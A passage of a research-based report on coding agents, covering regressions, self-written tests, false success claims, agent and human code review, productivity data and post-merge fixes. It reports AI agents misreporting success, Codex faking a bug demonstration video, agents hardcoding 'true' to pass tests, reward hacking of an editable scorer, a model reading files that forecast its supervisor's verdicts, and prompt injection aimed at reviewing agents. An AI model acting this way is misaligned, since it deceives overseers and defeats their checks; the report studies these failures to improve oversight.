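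Feedback after every round doesn't necessarily prevent regressions. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks from 68 Python projects, with each task based on a period of real development that averaged 233 days. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Most of the models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

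The same study compared the models' successful solutions with the developers' own. All 20 models scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity, although 15 scored better on a check of surface style, such as naming and line length. If Cuadron and Gupta are right, code with a lower maintainability score won't necessarily make the next request fail, as long as it works.

SWE-CI probably overstates how often an ordinary agent causes regressions. The agent that writes the code is instructed not to run any tests, so it can't find out that it has broken something until the next round begins.

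## Tests and agent reviewers as substitutes for human checking

An agent's mistakes have to be caught before the next request because later work builds on them. Developers who no longer read every change often rely on the agent's own tests or on a second agent that reviews the code. Both catch fewer mistakes than one might expect, mainly because neither has an independent source for the right answer.

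### One misunderstanding in both the code and its test

Suppose the shop's developer asks for "five resets per hour per account" and means at most five in any 60 minutes. The agent takes this to mean five per clock hour, so its counter starts again at 14:00. It then writes a test:

```python
def may_reset(account, now):
    start = now.replace(minute=0, second=0, microsecond=0)
    return count_resets(account, since=start) < 5

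def test_reset_limit():
    for minute in range(50, 55):
        assert request_reset("ana", at=time(13, minute))
    assert not request_reset("ana", at=time(13, 56))
    assert request_reset("ana", at=time(14, 0))
```

The test passes, but an attacker can still send ten emails in two minutes, five at 13:59 and five at 14:00. A correct version would fail the last line of the test, because it would still count the five resets since 13:50 and refuse the request at 14:00.

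*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Django in which a database filter should accept only True and False. An agent added a test and a check that the value was one of those two. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the filter still accepted 1, and the hidden test failed.

This helps explain why agents' own passing tests were such weak evidence in BOBA-Bench. Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write tests from the specification alone and ran them on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the test sets, depending on the model. Some of the remaining sets may not have run, since 11% to 24% of all the test sets could not be executed.

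Running the agent again may not reveal the misunderstanding either. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. Of its failed runs, 68% were on tasks where all five attempts produced a plausible patch and none passed, because it misread the task the same way each time. Faulty tasks may explain some of these failures, since an OpenAI audit cited by Cuadron and Gupta found defects in more than 16% of the benchmark.

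Older tests in the project can mislead an agent too. In one BOBA-Bench chain, Claude Fable 5 correctly removed a colon from a library's output for request 2, but two of the project's old tests still required the colon. At request 4, in a new conversation, Fable noticed that those tests were failing, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed. Restoring the colon made the hidden tests from requests 2 and 3 fail. A developer could have prevented this by updating the old tests along with request 2.

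### False reports of success

An agent's closing message is also weak evidence that it completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with what had changed in a database. Coding agents worked on tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. They claimed success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with an explicit claim of success or failure. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, so this rate may not apply to current agents.

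On customer-service tasks, newer models falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures for an airline and 48% for a shop, but only 3% for a telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. An independent check may discourage false claims, but only one of the three services had one, so other differences could explain the low rate. Across all the tasks, the share of failures in which a model falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

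*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a possible reason for false reports of success. The coding agent it tested almost always reported success on business tasks, whether or not the outcome was right. A wrong field name produced an error that the agent could fix, but a bad business decision produced no error, so the agent treated the task as finished once its code ran.

Models asked to review the record of each run did not reliably detect false successes. Advani tested five models as judges by measuring how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65% with any prompt. The judges tended to accept confident wording regardless of what had happened in the run. A simple classifier trained on the words in labelled runs reached about 83%. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the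 false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it did worse on types of task absent from its training data.

Even an agent's demonstration can be false. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Luu asked for proof, and Codex produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

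### Tests that agents can see

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, as StrongDM's agents did when they wrote code that simply returned "true". *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by having agents build entire systems, from parsers to operating-system kernels. The agents can use one set of tests while they work, but their score comes from a held-out set they can't see. If an agent passes 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of the held-out ones, the visible score overstates the quality of its work. The gap doesn't prove that the agent cheated, because the agent may have misread a requirement that the visible tests didn't cover.

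*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tests agents in a workspace that contains a flawed scoring program, which the agent can sometimes edit. An independent program then recalculates the score in a separate environment, using data the agent can't reach.

Cuadron and Gupta accidentally found a related problem in an experiment where they sometimes told agents that correct work was wrong. Files in the agents' workspace showed when these false alarms would come. GPT-5.6 Sol read at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra read them in at most 1%. Sol resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of the false alarms, but after only 1.4% once the researchers moved the files out of its reach. Sol was right to leave correct code alone, but while it could read the files, the experiment didn't show how it would respond to a supervisor it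 couldn't predict.

### Agents as code reviewers

A team could have a second agent review each change before merging it. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models as reviewers, each on 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, though agents had submitted them as complete. They paired each of these with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers weren't told who had written the code, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

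A reviewer can catch every mistake by rejecting everything, so a useful measure has to count both kinds of error. Youden's J does this:

J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that approves everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23.0% of the wrong code and accepted 92.2% of the correct code, so its J was 0.230 + 0.922 − 1, or about 0.15. No other model did better:

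| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

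False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most changes are correct. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes and 50 are wrong. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 would catch about 12 of the mistakes and reject 74 correct changes. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 30 but reject 555 correct changes.

Some models were also more likely to accept wrong code if they had written it. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations. A team that uses an agent reviewer should therefore probably choose a different model from the one that wrote the code.

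Review was harder in this experiment than usual because each wrong implementation had already passed its author's checks. Some of the benchmark's specifications and tests are faulty, so some of the code counted as wrong may have been defensible.

Agents look much better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether AI can both write and review code with little supervision. The researchers collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. People had found a bug in each change, either before or after it was merged. Review agents saw each original change but weren't told that it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

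But every change in this benchmark had a known bug, and false alarms didn't affect the score. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. A person could dismiss the unimportant ones, but an unattended system also has to recognise when a change is safe to merge, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The agents' bug detection was also up to 25.5% lower on code from two large company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other parts of the project or evidence from running it. Agents also sometimes trusted misleading comments or descriptions of the change.

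Prompting agent reviewers to explore more raised detection by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. It is less clear that agent reviewers improve results in practice. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, which linked agent involvement to faster decisions in some cases but not to better reviews.

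### Whether running the code helps reviewers

The reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested mostly read code, and even Opus 5 ran it in only 9.7% of its turns. In BOBA-Bench, reviewers wrote and ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but this changed their acceptance and rejection rates by no more than two percentage points. A reviewer that misreads the specification can write a misleading test, just as the code's author can.

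Reviewers do much better when they receive reliable test results. Guo and colleagues tested six models as reviewers of 122 submissions from an agent running on GPT-5.4, of which 90 were wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the wrong submissions and 62% of the correct ones when it had organised but unchecked notes on each patch. It judged all 122 correctly when it had results from the benchmark's official tests. With those results, even Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six, rejected 98% of the wrong submissions and none of the correct ones.

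The reviewers mainly had to read the results of the official tests, which had already determined which submissions were correct. The researchers therefore treat the reviewers' results as an upper limit. For a more realistic test, they used automatic checks and tests written by a model, and a small model reviewed the cases that these left undecided. This system rejected 76% of the wrong submissions but also 66% of the correct ones, so its J was at most 0.10.

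The model-written tests added little information. Patches that passed one were correct 30% of the time, about the same rate as all submissions that changed any code. A failed test was somewhat better evidence, since 82% of the patches that failed one were wrong. These rates are based on a small sample, because the automatic checks and tests together decided only 36 of 121 cases.

Just telling a reviewer that the tests passed may not help either. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which this had no significant effect on two model reviewers. If the agent wrote the tests itself, reviewers may be right to ignore such a claim.

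### One message after a failure

Agents can make good use of a reliable outside check, even if it gives them very little information. In another BOBA-Bench experiment, a program ran the hidden tests after each request. If any failed, the agent received only the message that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification" and got one chance to repair it, in a new conversation, before the next request.

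On average across the ten models, this raised the share of chains with fully correct final code from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points:

| Model | Correct at the end, alone | Correct at the end, with the message | Chains with a regression, alone | Chains with a regression, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
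| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |

These figures come from one attempt per chain, so some differ slightly from the eight-attempt averages given earlier. With the message, GLM-5.3 did about as well as Opus 5.5 without it. The message also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent starting each repair without the conversation in which it wrote the code.

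Coding agents repaired more of their mistakes when they were told which tests had failed. In the original conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes in one round when the message didn't name the failing tests, and about 46% when it did. Repeating the message without the names took about three rounds to reach 46%, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. In new conversations, Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes when it was told which tests had failed and 16.8% when it wasn't. But it also broke other tests more often when it had the names, in 12.0% of repair rounds compared with 7.2%.

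Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the program wrongly rejected one correct change in ten, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra completed at most two percentage points fewer chains than with a perfect supervisor. That experiment used 100 chains and kept each chain in one conversation, so the true drop could be several points larger. When repairs happened in new conversations, rejecting half of all correct changes eliminated Opus 5.5's entire gain.

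A supervisor can therefore help while contributing very little. Opus 5.5 needed about two messages per chain of 20 requests, and Opus 4.8 about five. Nobody had to read the code, find a mistake or suggest a fix. The hard part is knowing when to send a message, for which the experiment relied on tests that the projects' developers had written.

The message could also come from a program that compares each day's exported total with the payments the shop's bank received and tells the agent whenever they differ. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one of their automatic checks costs about a tenth of a cent to run, not counting the work of writing the tests.

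Today's agent reviewers would be poor substitutes for such a check. At the rates above, Opus 5.5 would send the message after only 23% of the mistakes. If the benefit shrank in proportion, the average gain would fall from eight points to about two, and false alarms could cancel much of what remained.

### Random tests in place of review

Luu argues that heavy automatic testing can make routine code review unnecessary. He bases this on his experience at the chip company Centaur, which he left in 2013. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 chip designers and 20 test engineers. Engineers rarely wrote tests by hand and instead built programs that generated random tests, which could find problems nobody had thought to look for.

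About 80% of the machines ran new tests, and the rest repeated tests that had found bugs before. Running all the old tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change. One or two engineers sorted through the failures and fixed test generators that raised false alarms. Engineers reviewed a colleague's code only when the colleague wanted help with something tricky. According to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug per year.

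This is a strong result, but it comes from one person's account of a company where people designed the chips. Half of those engineers worked on testing, a share few software companies could match. Luu also says that people who adopted similar methods for software immediately found bugs, some in major web browsers. That shows random testing is useful, but not that a team can stop reviewing code. At Luu's current company, people still review the fixes that agents produce from customer complaints.

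Random testing works best when a program can work out the right result for any input. Compilers, databases, file-format readers and encryption libraries often meet this condition, as do rewrites of existing programs, such as the Rust version of Bun. The tests also have to take little time and computing power to repeat, and somebody has to maintain the input generators and investigate failures. Most websites and business programs meet these conditions only in part. For example, a program can check whether an order's total is correct, but not whether customers will understand the checkout page.

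Random testing suits the reset limit well. The developer could write the rule that no account may receive more than five reset links in any 60 minutes, and a program could test the code against it with thousands of random request times. It would soon find a case that breaks the rule, with five links sent just before 14:00 and five just after. But if the agent wrote the rule, it might write "in any clock hour", and its faulty code would pass every test. So the developer could skip reading the code and the tests, but she would still have to read the rule.

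## What human review catches and what it costs

Few companies test as heavily as Centaur did, so many teams still have a person read an agent's change before merging it. The reviewer may know things about the business that nobody has told the agent. But careful reading is slow, and agents keep producing more changes to review.

### What reading can reveal

A reviewer usually starts with the agent's description, the test results, and the added and deleted lines. She can run the new version herself, comment, ask for a revision, or approve the change.

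For the reset limit that counted by clock hour, the pull request shows the line that sets the minutes to zero, so a reviewer who knows that the shop wants at most five resets in any 60 minutes can spot the mistake in seconds. The version that shares a counter with the login page is harder to catch because the agent didn't edit that page, so the pull request doesn't show it. The reviewer has to remember that the page uses the same counter.

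Some mistakes look correct to anyone who doesn't know the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes functions with such errors planted in them. One divided a yearly insurance premium by 365 instead of the actual number of days, which was the convention. Another flagged an aircraft for maintenance only when it had passed both of two usage limits, although either should have been enough. The reviewers were AI models, and they caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A human reviewer who doesn't know the convention has the same problem, but an insurer's own developer may well know it.

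Even before coding agents, reviewers were not especially good at finding bugs. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements or the purpose of a change. A 2015 Microsoft paper concluded that reviews mostly miss deep logic errors. Language models may not help reviewers much. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given a model's review found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

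### How people review agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only by other agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

This looks as if people neglect agents' work in particular, but a comparison within the same projects suggests otherwise:

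| In projects with both kinds of pull request | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Had only human reviewers, among those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often in both kinds of pull request, but on agents' pull requests a much larger share of their comments told an agent what to do. Someone may write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" after reading the code carefully or without reading it at all. The other human comments aren't all assessments either, because the classifier put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism.

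Duma and colleagues also could not tell when maintainers read a change and merged it without commenting, so people probably read more changes than these figures show. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found a human reviewer on 55.7% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026. The share ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. But these counts exclude the pull request's author, so a developer who reads Claude Code's work on her own computer and submits it under her own name doesn't count as a reviewer.

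People who review agents' code seem somewhat wary of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people did 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they reported checking both in much the same ways.

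### Where the extra code goes

If people review more code and ask for more revisions, a company may write much more code without finishing much more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tested this with records from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a platform that tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and the status of tasks.

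The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences analysis. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, this method compares the change in the first firm's work from winter to summer with the change in the second firm's over the same months. Chen and Stratton argue that early and late adopters would have developed similarly without the tools, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some firms much longer than others for reasons that have little to do with growth. Still, a firm that is about to expand might speed up its approval.

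After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. They did not clearly finish more work, as measured by tasks and projects completed in the planning tool Jira, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become larger either, judging by how long a model predicted each would take. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

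The paper's November update covers 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that in the updated results, pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, although the second figure is only borderline significant. Pull requests took 56% longer to be approved, and comments per change rose by 39%. The updated paper also estimates that developers' coding labour fell by 23% and their review labour rose by 43%. Agents therefore saved time on writing code, but the extra review used up part of that time.

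Review may not be the only reason that output lags behind code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that successive AI tools together raised commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers blame human bottlenecks for the difference. It also says that app stores received more releases without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews, so some of the extra software may have been worth less.

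### The burden on reviewers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal only in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

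People reviewed 89% of pull requests at first and 68% by the end. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. found no increase in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. These findings are some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measures can miss outages and slow damage to the code.

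Reviewers at this company commented on a smaller share of changes, while those in Chen and Stratton's firms typically commented more. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target for merged pull requests, so its developers had unusually strong reasons to merge changes quickly. Teams under less pressure may let the review queue grow instead.

Waiting times and comment counts also don't measure how tiring the work is. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) distinguishes the effort of checking, repairing and integrating AI output from the mental strain of choosing among many plausible suggestions. An engineer who asks for a data-validation layer may get several versions with optional settings and helper functions, and then use the time they saved on typing to decide what to delete.

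Gəruslu suggests making small requests, setting fixed periods for review, and having senior engineers check code that affects security or architecture. The advice is sensible, but the paper draws on seven practitioner articles and one academic study and does not measure the burden of review. Survey evidence is also limited. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of 377 engineers and managers named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but the survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

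### When review pays

Whether a review is worth the time depends on how much damage it prevents. Let *e* be the share of changes that contain an error, *q* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of reviewing one change. Review pays when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 5% of changes contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and each review takes 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, although 5% is close to the rate at which agents failed new requests on correct code in BOBA-Bench. If an uncaught error causes ten hours of extra work, a review saves 18 minutes on average, three more than it takes. If the error causes five hours of extra work, the review saves only nine minutes and isn't worth doing. A review breaks even when an uncaught error causes eight hours and 20 minutes of extra work.

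The catch rate is the least certain of these numbers because Duma and colleagues, Chen and Stratton, and He and colleagues measured how much people review, not what share of the errors they find.

Reviewers can also reject correct changes. If they do this to a share *f* of them, and each false rejection costs *r*, review pays when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *r*

If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct changes and each wrong rejection wastes an hour, the average loss is 2.85 minutes per change, which cancels nearly all of the three-minute gain in the first example. For comparison, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* projects that if ten of 100 programs are buggy, AI reviewers will wrongly reject 3.3 of the 90 correct ones, or 5.3 if they must also explain their verdicts and propose fixes.

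Review is more valuable when errors compound. Suppose the five-hour mistake stays in the code for ten more requests and raises the chance of failure on each by ten percentage points. On average, it causes one more failure. If that failure also wastes five hours, the total loss is ten hours, enough to justify the review that wasn't worth doing before.

A quick look at an agent's change can be a better use of time than a careful review. Suppose 5% of changes contain an error, and each missed error wastes ten hours. If the first three minutes of review catch 20% of the errors, they save an average of six minutes per change. If the next 12 minutes catch another 40%, they save only as much time as they take. A reviewer who approves a change without comment is therefore not always being careless.

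The shop could use this to decide which changes need a careful review. A mistake in the order export can corrupt months of accounts, so a change there is worth the full 15 minutes, while a change to the wording of an internal page probably isn't. But the formula includes only errors, so it leaves out the later work a reviewer saves the team by rejecting a forbidden package or an unnecessary framework.

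### The case for ending routine review

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should take over most of this work. The argument has four main premises:

1. Agents can find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed at lower cost than human reviewers.
2. People who review agents' code provide little real assurance, because careful checking takes too much effort and they approve whatever looks right.
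3. Human review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write.
4. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

Monperrus concludes that agents should approve most changes, while people write requirements and step in when an agent is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still approve new architecture, legally regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements the agents don't have.

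The first premise goes beyond the evidence. Monperrus cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which models wrote review comments that were in many cases about as good as people's, but a good comment on one bug doesn't show that the model would find the others. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments, although about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. This suggests a model can add to human review, but not that it can replace it. Agent reviewers in BOBA-Bench also did little better than guessing.

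Monperrus acknowledges that agents may miss bugs and proposes requiring several of them to agree before a change is approved. This would catch more errors, but also block more correct work. If three agents each wrongly rejected 7.8% of correct changes, as Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench, and their mistakes were independent, they would block about 22% of correct changes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agents in a pull request, and Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this.

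Evidence is mixed on whether people rubber-stamp agents' code. Monperrus claims they do, but cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents. The rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues found is better evidence for the claim. But at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people took longer to review, commented more and requested more revisions. Woodruff had written that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's paper.

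The third premise has much better support, since both studies found that review became a bottleneck. Slow review can still be useful. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not significantly change even as pull requests rose by more than a third, and infers that reviewers caught the extra mistakes. That may be right, but 79% of the firms also used AI review tools, and the number of bug reports is a poor measure of how serious the bugs were.

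Monperrus gives no calculation for the fourth premise. In the invented example, it holds only for changes where a mistake would waste less than about eight hours. It is therefore a good argument against requiring a person to review every change, but not against having people review the most important ones.

Apparently routine work may need human review without the agent detecting it. Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements the agents lack, and the shop's reset limit is one such change. The agent lacked the information that "per hour" meant any 60 minutes and that the team forbids new packages, and it had no reason to flag either point as uncertain. Someone who knows the shop may have to read the change to discover that it needed review.

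### Whether supervisors keep the skill to judge code

If developers stop writing code and only set goals for agents, they may gradually lose the ability to tell good code from bad. They may also lose their knowledge of the systems they work on, as HumanLayer's developers did when they stopped reading their agents' code. New developers might never acquire this ability or knowledge. Gəruslu expects junior developers to spend more time prompting agents and doing the first check of the results, which requires them to judge code before they have written much of it.

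In the November update that Woodruff describes, developers at the firms spent less time coding and more time reviewing. About 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. If people get to know code mainly by working on it themselves, fewer of them will know it well as agents write more of it.

These figures measure how developers spend their time, not whether they are getting worse at judging code. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which sustained reliance on AI eroded people's skills, but they did not test skills at the company they studied. Managers there opened about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, so some people who had written little code became more involved in producing it. But by the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, so opening one may not have given managers much practice.

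In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The cause could be declining skill, larger changes, less time to read them, or code that nobody on the team wrote.

A decline in skill would make review harder to justify. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 60% to 40%, a mistake would have to waste 12.5 hours, instead of just over eight, before a 15-minute review saved time on average. A team might then cut back on review, leaving its developers with even less practice.

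Teams could check whether reviewers are getting worse at catching errors by planting known errors in copies of real pull requests and recording how many each reviewer finds. Repeating the test every few months, with some correct changes mixed in, would show whether reviewers were missing more errors or raising more false alarms. Comparing developers who still write code with those who only supervise agents would help show whether regular coding maintains the skill, although the better programmers may be the ones who choose to keep coding.

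## Repairs and changes after agent code is accepted

Mistakes that reviewers miss go into the main version of the code, and somebody may have to repair them weeks later, so a merged change is only a provisional success. If the shop merges a reset limit that shares its counter with the login page, customers get locked out and complain, and somebody has to repair the change. A study that follows changes only until they are merged would still count this one as a success for the agent.

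### Ways to follow a merged change

Some researchers look for later pull requests that repair a merged change. Others track every line the change added until a later commit edits or deletes it.

Both methods can mislead. A count of fixes leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as the orders missing from the shop's export. A count of changed lines includes edits that don't correct a mistake, such as raising the shop's reset limit from five to ten. It also misses bad lines that stay unchanged for years, like those in the shop's old discount system, which nobody dared to touch.

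Studies of changed lines usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which developers modify agent and human lines that have not yet been changed. If developers modify 8 of every 10,000 surviving agent lines and 10 of every 10,000 surviving human lines on a given day, the hazard ratio for agent code is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent code tends to last longer than human code.

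If the ratio stays constant over time, the surviving shares are related by

S_agent = S_human^HR

where S is the share of lines still unchanged and HR is the hazard ratio. For example, if 70% of human lines survive for six months, a ratio of 0.8 means that about 75% of agent lines do, and a ratio of 1.5 means that about 59% do.

### Later fixes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from the same popular repositories, 6,774 by agents and 5,044 by people. For each one, they searched for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix, edited at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days.

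Two changes can touch the same file without one repairing the other, so Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the second change in each pair fixed a problem that the first had introduced. A person rechecked 60 of the pairs classified as fixes and agreed on 54. Among the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one verified this way.

The comparison between agents and people covers 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests from the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

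Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *h* is the share of human changes that need a fix, odds 1.62 times as high give agents a rate of

1.62*h* / (1 + 0.62*h*)

If 3% of people's merged changes needed a verified fix in their first month, the agents' rate would be about 4.8%, or 48 fixes per 1,000 changes instead of 30. The confidence interval runs from 33 to 69 fixes, so even at the upper end, more than 90% of agent changes would have no verified fix in that month.

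The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses fixes that take longer than 30 days or edit only other files. For example, it wouldn't count a repair to the shop's shared counter that changed only the login page, which the agent never edited.

About half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. Among agents' pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. A team that can't monitor every change after release could start with those that took many commits.

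Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests had a revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. But the comparison doesn't adjust for differences between repositories, and at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from repositories with no human changes in the sample.

Kraishan also identified reverts from commit messages in the history of each pull request's most-changed file. As described, this method could count a revert of someone else's change to that file. This may partly explain why Kraishan's human revert rate is nearly five times the human fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, although Kraishan's longer period must also contribute.

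### How long the lines last

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on the method. The November study covers 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories. Agents and people submitted this code between December 2024 and July 2025, and the researchers followed it until the end of 2025.

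The study compared human-written code with code from two classes of tool. The supervised class includes Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The other class contains only Devin, which its maker presents as an autonomous software engineer.

The comparison between human and agent code depends on which files are counted. Human pull requests contained nearly all the third-party and automatically generated code, most of it in one bundled file. Projects replace such files as a whole, which modifies every line. With this code included, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with 20% to 22% of agents' lines. Without it, the human figure fell to 25.0%. Most of the analyses therefore exclude this code and use the remaining 644,177 lines.

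Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses, which differed in how they tracked lines, what they counted as a modification and whether large pull requests had more weight than small ones. Half compared code across all the repositories. These are the results of that half, with 22 analyses for each class:

| Code, compared with human code | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
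| Supervised tools, lines treated as independent | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Supervised tools, errors clustered by repository | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Devin, lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Devin, errors clustered by repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Lines in the same project tend to change together, and clustering by repository accounts for this when estimating the margin of error. Suppose a project's developers reformat its code, changing 10,000 lines in one commit. An analysis that treats lines as independent would count this as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence that the code doesn't last, although the developers made only one decision.

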